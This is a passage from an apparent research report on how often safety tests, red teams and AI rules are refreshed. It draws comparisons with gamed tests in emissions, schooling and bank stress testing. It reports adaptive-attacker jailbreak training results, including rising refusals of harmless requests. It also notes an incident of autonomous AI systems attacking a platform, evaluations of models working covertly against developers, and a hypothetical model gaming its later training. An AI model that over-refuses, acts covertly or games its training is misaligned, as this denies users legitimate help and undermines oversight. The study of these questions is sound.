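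The most informative comparison is between this method and training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both trained versions also learned from ordinary conversations, to maintain the quality of their answers.

| Test | Starting model | Fixed attacks | Adapting attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
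| Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmful answers, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Wins against GPT-4o in ordinary conversation | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

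(The first four rows use requests written to get past a model's safeguards.)

Training against the adapting attacker clearly improved results on three of the four attack tests but not on the fourth. The largest gain was on WildJailbreak, which is also the test least independent of the training data, because the original requests used in training came from the same collection. The model trained on fixed attacks soon resisted them almost perfectly during training, so its weaker results elsewhere are a case of overfitting to a fixed specification.

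The attacker also overfitted when it was trained against a frozen defender, using one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whatever request it started from. When the defender kept adapting, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. An automated red team trained against a single version of a model is therefore likely to report many variants of one weakness.

Liu and colleagues also tried three automated attack methods that adjust to a model's answers and were not used in training. Against the 14-billion-parameter model, the success rates of two methods fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and from 17.0% to 10.5%. The third, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. These figures compare the trained model with the starting model, so they don't show how much training on fixed attacks would have achieved.

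Judging errors seem unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because different judges scored the three automated methods. Liu and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a judge from another developer, and the model still did well when the original judge scored it.

### Needless refusals and lost ability

The drawbacks varied more between models than the gains did. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refused few harmless requests, although the share it failed to answer on WildJailbreak rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that share rose from 1.6% to 6.4%, and its win rate in ordinary conversation fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. The worst case was a version of Llama with its safety training removed. It learned to refuse most harmful requests but also stopped answering almost a fifth of harmless ones.

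Some of the loss comes from safety training itself, whether or not the attacker adapts. Without training on ordinary conversation, the Qwen model's win rate fell to 21.0% with the adapting attacker and to 22.5% with fixed attacks. Adding that training restored the win rate in both cases but made the model less safe. With the adapting attacker, harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 27.2% to 37.2%.

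Without that practice, training against the adapting attacker took 44% to 48% longer and used about 50% more training samples, so a little of its advantage may come from more training. With the practice, the two methods took almost the same time on the Llama model. The comparison in the table is therefore fair, but it covers only two extremes, an attacker that changes at every step and one that never changes. It doesn't show whether updating the attacker every hundred steps would have worked as well.

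### Does a new team find what the old one missed?

In self-play, the same network attacks and defends. The attacker adapts constantly but never brings in outside knowledge, so the model doesn't learn to resist types of attack that it can't generate itself. This is the main reason to bring in a new red team, whether of people or a different model.

There is little direct evidence on the effect of changing the red-teamers, but the crowd-worker experiment offers a small clue. In the group whose model stayed the same, different people took part in different rounds, and the share of sentences that fooled the model hardly changed, so new people alone did not make the attacks more successful. However, the workers were not chosen for different expertise, and the success rate does not show whether they found new kinds of attack.

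OpenAI has supported independent tests of its models before release since GPT-4, and lets outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, outside assessments covered areas such as long-running autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Using several teams widens the search, but when each examines a different area, nobody learns what a second team would have found in the same area. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic argued at the time that there are too many ways to design such tests for one research team to explore them all. This argument is plausible and comes from people with experience of the work, but it isn't a measured result.

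Developers could measure the value of a new red team by having it and the old team attack the same version of a model without sharing notes. Suppose the old team finds 40 faults and the new team finds 30, with 12 faults on both lists. The old team found 12 of the new team's 30 faults, or 40%, so its own 40 faults are perhaps 40% of all the faults, which would total about 100. Together the teams found 58, which would leave about 42 undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate would be too low if both teams used similar methods, because they would tend to find the same faults and miss the same ones.

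The developer would also have both teams attack the retrained model for the same number of hours, to separate the effect of new people from the effect of another round. The returning team would probably be quicker to check whether the repairs worked, while the new team's results would show how far the repairs had been fitted to the returning team's habits.

New red teams add little if they have the same restricted access as the old ones. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, discusses an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The company argues that testing finished models could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Any number of new teams would have missed it if they had tested only the finished model.

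### What auditors' experience suggests

Accounting has a longer record of replacing examiners, because some countries require companies to change auditors after a fixed term. Accountants call this rotation, although it changes the examiner and not the questions. Supporters argue that auditors grow reluctant to challenge a client they have known for years. Opponents reply that a new auditor doesn't know the business and will miss things at first.

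Research has found signs of both effects. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied China, where the partner in charge of an audit has to change but the firm can stay. Auditors corrected companies' draft accounts more often in the outgoing partner's last year and in the incoming partner's first year. The new partner had not yet arrived when corrections first rose, so partners may be more careful when they know that a successor will soon see their work.

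Italy requires companies to change their entire audit firm periodically. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* that incoming firms put extra effort into the first year, but the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later.

A new partner at the same firm inherits the firm's files and can ask colleagues who know the client, while a new firm largely starts again. That could explain why changing partners in China looked beneficial and changing firms in Italy looked harmful, although the two studies also differ in country and in how they measured quality. For red teams, the comparison suggests replacing individuals more often than organizations, and keeping good records of what earlier teams tried.

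Accounting standards change slowly, so an auditor's knowledge of a client remains useful for years, but a red team's knowledge of a particular model may be out of date within months. Replacing a red team may therefore lose less useful knowledge than replacing an auditor. The team's knowledge of the company's training methods, monitoring systems and staff probably lasts longer than its knowledge of the model.

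### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have invited outside assessors to work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

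The arrangements give assessors very different amounts of time to learn. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had promised "ongoing" access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project at OpenAI for six of its people. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December and a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. If the Italian experience applies here, assessors with so little time will still be learning how the company works when they have to write their reports.

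Assessors learn more slowly when they have limited contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx thinks employees are the people who point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

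Anthropic's arrangement carries more of the opposite risk, that assessors become too close to the company. Some of the usual reasons for worry don't apply. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), states that Anthropic does not pay METR for the work and can't veto its reports, and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either. But assessors who upset a company could still lose the access they need for the work, much as an accounting firm that upsets a client can lose its fees.

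Personal ties are harder to remove. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, partly because METR reports that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the independence rules for accountants. The opinion piece was published before the team started work and doesn't show that these ties changed any finding. But the ties matter when choosing a successor, because a new team from the same social circle would have them too.

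METR's published reviews give a first indication of how a returning assessor behaves. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development, and in November it reviewed the same part of the August report. In the November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Having reviewed Anthropic before did not stop METR from disagreeing publicly on this point. One disagreement can't show whether METR would be equally frank about a more damaging finding, or whether a new assessor would have raised other objections.

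Confidentiality makes an assessor harder to replace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A successor with only the published version would need the same access and much of the same time to reconstruct what METR had seen. Giving successors an unredacted record would reduce this repeated work. Under Transluce's agreement, its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could pass them on to later assessors, though the published terms don't mention this.

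The four assessors at OpenAI are not providing four independent checks on the same question. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research has previously worked with OpenAI to test its methods for preventing deceptive behaviour and to measure reward-seeking. That experience should help Apollo know where to look, but Apollo may be slower to question methods it helped develop.

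Replacing red-team members gradually could preserve most of the team's knowledge while bringing in new ideas. If a team of six replaced two members every six months, each person would spend 18 months inside the company, and four members would always know its systems. Everyone would also know that a newcomer would soon read their work, which seems to have helped in China. This approach has a similar weakness to replacing a fifth of a test's questions at a time, because assumptions shared by the whole organization could pass from one member to the next. A second organization would therefore need to examine the same question from time to time.

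OpenAI's pilot may offer a way to measure what that adds. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's plans for two of the groups. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Apollo Research will assess whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers. If both groups examined the same run and listed their findings before sharing them, the overlap would give a direct estimate of how much each had missed.

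## What happened when regulators revised tests that were being gamed?

When regulators revised a test that people had learned to game, the gap between official results and real performance narrowed, then began to widen again. Europe's new emissions test cut the gap for ordinary cars from about 30% to 8%, but five years later it had grown by about four points. A new mathematics test in an American school district erased about half a school year of apparent progress, but three years later scores had returned to their previous level. The US Federal Reserve writes new scenarios for its bank stress tests every year, but the results hardly changed between the two years that researchers compared most closely.

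### Car emissions in Europe

In 2009 the European Union adopted limits on the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The limits apply to emissions measured in a laboratory test, which at the time was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). This test was gentler than normal driving, and its rules gave carmakers some freedom in how they prepared a car for it, so they could meet part of their targets by lowering test results without lowering emissions on the road. From September 2017 the EU replaced the NEDC in stages with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP).

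The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, compares official figures with the fuel use that German drivers record on a website. The gap is the percentage by which real emissions exceed the official value. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) also uses readings from the fuel meters that the EU has required in new cars since 2021. The table leaves out plug-in hybrids.

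| Year of registration | Official test | Real-world data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NEDC | Drivers' records | 4% |
| 2016 | NEDC | Drivers' records | about 37% |
| 2018 | NEDC | Drivers' records | 30% |
| 2018 | WLTP | Drivers' records | about 8% |
| 2023 | WLTP | Drivers' records | 12% |
| 2021 | WLTP | On-board meters | 18% |
| 2023 | WLTP | On-board meters | 19% |

The two rows for 2018 give the fairest comparison because they cover cars from the same year. Almost all of the improvement came from higher official figures, not from cleaner cars. An earlier ICCT study found that WLTP values were on average about 21% higher than NEDC values. If a car's real emissions are 30% above its NEDC value and its WLTP value is 21% above that same NEDC value, the gap between its real emissions and its WLTP value is 1.30/1.21 − 1, or about 7%.

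How fast the gap has reopened is less certain. The drivers' records suggest that it grew by about 0.8 percentage points a year between 2018 and 2023, compared with an average of 2.2 under the NEDC, and that it stopped growing in 2024. But the estimates have changed from study to study. ICCT's first figure for 2018 was 14%, and ICCT (2024) put the gap at 14.1% in 2022, while the newest study finds 11–12% for 2021 to 2023. The on-board meters show a rise of 1.5 percentage points in two years, though the 2023 figure covers 13% of that year's cars.

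The 2023 figures of 12% and 19% differ because of the data behind them, not because the gap suddenly widened again. The website's users mostly drive their own cars, while companies buy about 60% of new cars in Europe, and earlier studies found that the gap was about eight percentage points larger for company cars.

The European Commission introduced both the WLTP and the meters to keep official values close to real driving. The Commission's first results, for cars registered in 2021, put the gap at 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesel cars, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. Those results came from a small batch of data, whereas Díaz and colleagues used nearly four million cars from the same year and found a gap of about 18% for both petrol and diesel. The European Environment Agency now publishes the readings, most recently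 for about nine million cars registered between 2021 and 2024, so regulators no longer depend on volunteers to check whether the test is still accurate.

### The weakness that the new test left open

A plug-in hybrid can run on its battery or its engine, so its official emissions value depends on an assumed share of battery driving. This share rises with the car's electric range. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and none on its battery. If the formula assumes 80% battery driving, the official value is 30 grams. If the owners rarely charge the car and the true share is 20%, it actually emits 120 grams. A bigger battery that raises the assumed share to 85% lowers the official value to 22.5 grams, even if the owners drive as before.

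The measured gap for plug-in hybrids rose from 265% for cars registered in 2021 to 401% for those registered in 2023. According to later figures from the campaign group Transport & Environment, reported in The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*, average real emissions rose from 138 to 145 grams between the 2023 and 2024 models, while the official value fell from 28 to 24. Plug-in hybrids made up about a tenth of new cars with engines between 2021 and 2023, but including them raises the average gap from 18% to 47%. The EU plans to correct the assumed share in 2027, and carmakers want it to cancel the correction.

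Because of the gap, official emissions have fallen more than real emissions under both tests. Between 2009 and 2020, official emissions fell by 26% and real emissions by 12%. The research institute TNO (2023) found a similar result in Dutch drivers' refuelling data, with values on the road changing by only half as much as official values. Between 2018 and 2023, official emissions from cars with engines fell by 16%, but estimated real emissions fell by just 1%. This last comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the 2018 estimate uses drivers' records and the 2023 estimate uses on-board meters, which show larger gaps. If we add about five percentage points to the real decline to correct for this, it is still less than half the official one.

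The Commission must now work out how to adjust for the gap without replacing the test again. If a manufacturer's gap grew, the EU would tighten that manufacturer's future targets to make up for the extra emissions. Under the law, these adjustments are expected from 2030, but Díaz and colleagues argue that the meters would make them possible from 2027. Manufacturers would then gain little from widening the gap, however they did it.

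### When schools change their tests

School tests show more clearly what happens after a test is replaced, because researchers can give students the old test again. In the 1980s, many American school districts judged schools by commercial standardized tests. These tests compared students with an earlier national sample, and by 1988 all 50 states appeared to be above the national average.

Newton's *What is the Sawtooth Effect?*, a report for the English exams regulator Ofqual, says that when a state switched to another publisher's test, scores tended to drop suddenly and then rise each year until the next switch, making a graph of them look like the teeth of a saw.

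Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-grade students in a large, poor urban district that had changed its test after 1986. In 1990 they gave the old test to 840 students in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's mathematics score in school years, where 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade and 0.1 is one month of school.

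| Year | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, last year of official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given again by the researchers | 3.8 |

By 1990 the official score was slightly above its 1986 level. But on the old test, students were about four months behind those of 1986, so most of the rise on the new test was specific to that test.

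The 1987 drop of five and a half months overstates the effect of students' unfamiliarity with the new test, because that test compared them with a more recent and stronger national sample. When Koretz and colleagues rescored the old test against a newer sample, the result fell by a month or two, so perhaps a quarter of the drop came from the change of sample.

Two more tests help identify the cause. About 135 students took another version of the new test, with different questions in the same format, and their scores differed from their official results by no more than a month. So they had not simply memorized the questions, and they didn't seem to try less hard when the result did not count. Other students took a test that covered the same content but included open-ended questions. After the researchers adjusted for its difficulty, which they had measured in two other districts, scores were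 seven months below the official ones in mathematics and three months below in reading. A district that brought in new questions every year but kept the format would have missed most of this inflation.

Scores did not always recover after a test was changed. When one district changed its test, reading scores fell by eight months, and three years later they had regained only one month.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, notes that the study names neither the district nor the tests, which makes it hard to check. The critique attributes inflated scores to lax test security. But the results from the second version count against leaked questions as the main cause in this district, because knowing the official questions would not have helped students answer different ones.

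Researchers also disagree about how regular the pattern is. Hoff (2000) quotes Koretz calling it "pretty much universal" for scores to start low, rise quickly for a couple of years, level off and then gradually decline. But the Center on Education Policy examined 55 trends in 16 states and found that scores were as likely to rise or fall as to level off (Education Week, 2009). That study looked at what happens after the early gains, so it does not contradict the initial drop.

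### Separating learning from familiarity

A rise in scores after a new test can include real learning. Newton distinguishes three ways in which teachers adapt:

- Realignment means teaching what the new syllabus covers. If statistics replaces calculus, students really do learn more statistics, though they also learn less calculus.
- Reallocation means spending more time on the parts of the syllabus that tend to come up. Students learn those parts better and the others worse.
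- Coaching means teaching tricks for particular kinds of questions. Students earn more marks without understanding the subject any better.

Results from the old test can't fully separate realignment from coaching in the American district, because some of the four-month decline could have come from teachers dropping topics that only the old test covered. The open-ended test is better evidence of coaching because it had the same content as the official test and differed mainly in format.

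Linn (2001), in *Assessments and Accountability (Condensed version)*, suggests comparing state results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no consequences for schools. The two sometimes show similar gains and sometimes conflict. Linn warns that a conflict doesn't prove the national test right, since the two may measure different things. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) point to a more specific prediction of the theory, that state scores should outpace national ones most in the early years of a new test. There is no obvious reason for general improvements in teaching to follow that timetable.

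Linn recommends new tests every year, equated with the old ones, and several different measures of achievement. New tests every year would stop schools from drilling last year's questions, though Linn acknowledges that they are expensive. Several measures are more likely to reveal coaching than one, provided that they use different formats.

### How examiners protect the first students

In England, performance drops similarly when the government reforms an exam, but the drop barely shows in the grades because exam boards lower the minimum mark for each grade for the first students who take the new exam. Under this principle, called comparable outcomes, students should get the grades they would have got under the old exam.

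Suppose 25% of students got the 70 marks needed for an A in the last year of an old exam. The next year's students did equally well in earlier exams, but only 20% reach 70 marks on the new paper, while 25% reach 67. The exam board sets the boundary at 67. A year later, teachers know the exam better, and 25% of a similar group reach 68 marks. If the board keeps applying the principle, it raises the boundary to 68.

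Rising grade boundaries show how quickly performance recovers after an exam is reformed. Ofqual's *An investigation into the ‘Sawtooth Effect’ in GCSE and AS/A level assessments* (2016) tracked these boundaries in more than 1,500 exam units after reforms in 2010 and 2011. Students take GCSEs at about 16, and some take A levels two years later. On average, boundaries rose fairly quickly for three years and more slowly after that. Ofqual estimated that the early rises corresponded to a change in results of about 2% a year, and the later ones to about 0.5% a year.

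Grade boundaries can also rise because an exam paper is easier, so Ofqual asked examiners in four subjects to rank students' work from before the reform, just after it and later. Their rankings mostly matched the boundaries. But not every exam followed the pattern, and Ofqual's figure of about three years for familiarity to develop is an average.

Without such adjustments, it is hard to tell whether students are learning more. GCSEs replaced an older set of exams in 1988. The share of students getting at least a C in English then rose from 44% to 58% in six years, and in mathematics from 37% to 47% in five. Newton argues that much of this rise may have come from familiarity with the new exams.

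Comparable outcomes prevent that kind of inflation but can hide real improvement. If a reform led to better teaching in every school, the grades would not show it. The method also assumes that the change affects everyone similarly. When only some schools coach their students, raising the boundary penalizes the schools that don't.

A temporary allowance can also become permanent by accident. Newton describes Alastair Pollitt's hypothesis about a mathematics exam that changed in 1986. Examiners accepted weaker work that year because the syllabus was unfamiliar. The next year, they may have forgotten the allowance and matched the new standard to the lowered one, then kept matching each year's standard to the previous year's.

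### Bank stress tests

In a stress test, the Federal Reserve describes a hypothetical recession and estimates how much each large US bank would lose in it. The results help determine how much capital, the money that absorbs losses, a bank must hold and how much it can pay its shareholders. Banks therefore have reason to avoid assets on which the test projects large losses and to make their own risk models resemble the Federal Reserve's.

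The Federal Reserve changes its stress test scenarios every year, which should make it harder for banks to prepare for a particular one. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) compared the published results from 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014. Projected losses in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated across the 18 banks tested in both years. Some of this correlation is expected, because a large bank will lose more than a small one in any recession.

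Their comparison of two scenarios from 2014 doesn't have this problem, because it measures losses as a percentage of each type of loan. Each scenario specified 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers. Yet the harsher scenario was in effect a scaled-up version of the milder one. For an average bank, losses in the milder scenario explained 96% of the variation between loan types in the harsher one. Bank of America's losses were a little over 25% worse in the harsher scenario for every type of loan.

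Glasserman and Tangirala do not show that banks gamed the test, because stable loan portfolios and similar scenarios would also produce predictable results. They worry that real crises are less predictable, so a bank could be well prepared for the test but badly prepared for a different kind of shock. They found no significant relationship between the losses announced for a bank and the change in its share price relative to the market, which suggests that investors were learning little from the test. They recommend using more scenarios and making them differ more from one another.

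### Predictable losses, volatile requirements

The Financial Services Forum, an association of the largest US banks, has the opposite complaint. It argues that results from such models are inherently volatile and that different assumptions could lead to very different results. It wants the Federal Reserve to be more open about its models.

Both complaints can be true, because the researchers measured whether the test identifies the same weaknesses each year, while the banks care about how much capital they must hold. If every bank's projected losses rise by a quarter, the two years' losses are still perfectly correlated, but every bank may suddenly need more capital.

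In April 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years to make the requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). If a bank's results vary randomly from year to year, averaging each result with the previous one halves the typical change in its requirement. Averaging also delays the response to a real change. If a bank takes on more risk and its result rises permanently from 3% to 5%, its requirement rises to only 4% in the first year.

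In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) issued a larger set of proposals, with the stated aims of transparency and public accountability. It invited public comment on its models and on changes to them, and proposed a regular process for disclosing such changes. It also proposed adding guides for more of the variables in each scenario. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, responded jointly with five other business groups. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted scenarios much like the ones it had proposed in October. It also kept banks' existing capital requirements until 2027 so that the next ones could reflect comments on the models.

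Disclosure lets outsiders find mistakes in the models, and a mistake can cost a bank billions of dollars in capital. But banks can also learn from it which assets a model treats too leniently. Guides for more variables would presumably make future scenarios easier to predict, and draft scenarios let banks see a test before they take it.

In *Stress Tests and Policy*, Feldberg and Metrick suggest separating the test's two purposes. Outside a crisis, they would use severe scenarios to learn about new risks but be cautious about forcing individual banks to change their capital quickly. Varying the scenarios would then be less disruptive. This seems the most promising way to reconcile the two complaints, although weaker consequences would also give banks less reason to reduce the risks the test finds.

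### When good results lead to tougher targets

Revising a target can discourage good performance. If a better result leads to a tougher target next time, the people being judged may gain by holding back. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because the target moves in only one direction.

Suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. Its regulator pays it $10 for every tonne below a target and charges it $10 for every tonne above. Reducing emissions to 90 tonnes costs the factory $20 a year, and reducing them to 80 costs $90. If the target stays at 100, the factory does best by emitting 80 tonnes, which earns it $200 − $90 = $110 a year.

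Now suppose that the first year's emissions become the second year's target:

| Emissions in year 1 | Profit in year 1 | Target in year 2 | Best profit in year 2 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 tonnes | $110 | 80 tonnes | −$90 | $20 |
| 90 tonnes | $80 | 90 tonnes | $10 | $90 |
| 100 tonnes | $0 | 100 tonnes | $110 | $110 |

The factory now does best by cutting nothing in the first year, because each tonne it cut would earn $10 immediately and cost $10 a year later. It emits 180 tonnes over the two years, compared with 160 under a fixed target.

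The change to the WLTP may have created a similar incentive. The EU defined its targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage reductions from a 2021 baseline, so higher test results around that time would make the later targets easier to meet. Transport & Environment's *Ending the cheating and collusion* estimated that raising WLTP results by 10 grams per kilometre would cancel more than half of the fuel savings expected by 2025. If carmakers did overstate emissions in the early years, that partly explains why the gap was small in 2018, and some of its later growth was a return to normal.

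The incentive to score badly at the start can be weaker when a target depends only partly on past results. Linn describes how Kentucky gave all its schools the same goal for the end of a 20-year period and required faster growth from those that started lower. If the targets rose in ten equal steps toward a goal of 100, a school that began at 40 would have a first target of 46, and one that began at 30 would have a first target of 37. Starting ten points lower would reduce the first target by nine points but would not change the final one.

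Ordinary RLHF should not produce a ratchet effect, because each update rewards the policy for responses it has just written, not for keeping future criteria easy. This may be why the method *CARE* could make its criteria stricter as the policy improved. But a model that reasoned about its later training could have the same incentive as the factory.

The simplest way for regulators to avoid or reduce the ratchet effect is to announce future targets and keep to them whatever the results. If the factory knew that its target would be 100 tonnes in the first year and 90 in the second, it would emit 80 in both. The promise has to be believable, though, because a regulator that sees costs fall faster than expected will be tempted to tighten the target early.

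Another way is to base each target on how others perform. If the factory's target depended only on the emissions of similar factories, its own reductions would not lower its target. Even if the target were the average emissions of ten factories, including its own, each tonne it cut would lower its target by only a tenth of a tonne, and it would keep $9 of the $10. This fails if the factories agree to cut less. Comparable outcomes work in a similar way, because one school's improvement has almost no effect on a national grade boundary.

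When that is impractical, moving the target only part of the way reduces the problem. If the second year's target fell by half of what the factory cut in the first year, the factory would keep $5 for each tonne of that cut and would do best by reducing emissions to 90 tonnes.

Replacing a test's questions while keeping its standard the same does not create a ratchet, because a good result does not make the next test harder to pass. Correcting a specific fault does not create one either. If the EU adjusts the assumed share of battery driving to match how people use plug-in hybrids, a carmaker gains nothing by making its cars worse. The proposed adjustment for a growing gap between test and real-world emissions is easier to game. If it penalizes only growth since a starting year, carmakers with a large gap in that year can keep it, and those that expect the rule have a reason to start with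 a large one.

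## How often can AI rules be revised, and what does revision cost?

In Europe, officials can change some technical details of AI law within a few months. Changing the duties themselves takes legislation, and the first such revision took about eight months. AI models improve much faster than either process can change the rules. When rules are revised, companies may have to prepare twice, and some put off investment. Europe's first revision also delayed the main protections by 12 to 16 months.

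### Who can change what

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are stricter for models that pose a "systemic" risk. Only legislators can change the bans. The European Commission can change some other parts through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents EU governments, objects within three months. They can extend that period by three months, or end it early by agreeing not to object.

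California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Nationally, six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The administration was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

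| What can change | Who can change it | How often someone must review it | What prompts a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: banned practices | Parliament and Council | Every year | Serious harms that no EU law covers adequately |
| AI Act: high-risk uses within eight listed areas | Commission, by delegated act | Every year | A risk at least equal to that of uses already listed |
| AI Act: the eight areas | Parliament and Council | By August 2028, then every four years | The Commission's evaluation |
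| AI Act: computing threshold for systemic risk | Commission, by delegated act | No fixed interval | Changes in technology, "when necessary" |
| AI Act as a whole | Parliament and Council | By August 2029, then every four years | The Commission's evaluation |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The EU's AI Office coordinates updates | At least every two years | New technology, new risks or experience with the Act |
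| SB 53: which developers it covers | California's legislature | Every year from 2027, by the state's technology department | New technology, research or standards |
| SB 53: a company's safety framework | The company | At least once a year | The company's own review |
| White House accord: minimum standards | The signatories and the administration | First version due by 31 January 2027 | Agreement between them |

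The European Commission's *Article 112* sets out the European intervals, except the one for the code of practice, which comes from a separate set of Commission answers. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### The first yearly review

A yearly review can rely on evidence that is already out of date. The European Commission published its first review of the AI Act, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act came into force. Commission staff had consulted governments in May and June 2025 and received 547 responses from companies, researchers and the public that summer. The most recent of the 3,791 reported AI incidents they examined dated from May 2025, a year before the report came out.

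Most of the governments consulted saw no need to change the bans, which had applied for only a few months and nobody was enforcing yet. Reviews can be too frequent to be useful, because a new rule produces little evidence until authorities have enforced it for a while.

The incident reports did reveal one gap, which was AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission concluded that the Act's existing ban on some manipulative AI systems did not cover these systems, because they do not manipulate the people they depict. It decided only to keep monitoring other concerns, including AI companions and mental-health chatbots.

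### How fast the models change

METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of software task a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length doubles 3.3 times a year, growing roughly tenfold. The table applies this rate to the intervals above.

| Interval | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Standard objection period for a delegated act | 3 months | 1.8 times |
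| First amendment of the AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 8 months | 5 times |
| Yearly review | 12 months | 10 times |
| Longest interval between reviews of the code of practice | 24 months | 100 times |
| General evaluation of the AI Act | 48 months | 10,000 times |

The comparison shows that a test chosen at one yearly review may be far too easy by the next. The last row is not a reliable forecast, since the trend may not continue for four years, and a tenfold increase in task length does not mean ten times the risk.

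The AI Act's *Article 51* (European Commission) presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that this figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act that applied from 27 July 2026.

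A single threshold for training computation can go out of date in two ways. More ordinary models exceed it as computing gets cheaper, and a dangerous model can stay below it as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years about 10^24 operations would achieve what once took 10^25. Raising the threshold would correct the first problem but worsen the second.

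The Commission can also supplement the threshold with benchmarks and other indicators. But according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed the threshold review as a priority for the year and the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority.

### Revising tests more often than duties

Thresholds and tests describe the technology directly, so they go out of date as it changes. A duty to assess risks or report serious incidents still makes sense when models are ten times as capable. Duties are also harder to revise, because legislators have to agree and companies may have to reorganize their work.

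The square-root rule from the earlier cost model gives a rough idea of how much the intervals could differ. It makes the best interval proportional to the square root of the cost of a refresh divided by the rate at which the specification goes stale. Suppose a duty costs 16 times as much to revise as a test and goes out of date a quarter as fast. Its best interval is then eight times as long, so a regulator that revised the test every six months would revise the duty every four years. These figures are invented, but they show how it could be reasonable to review the details every year and the whole law every four years.

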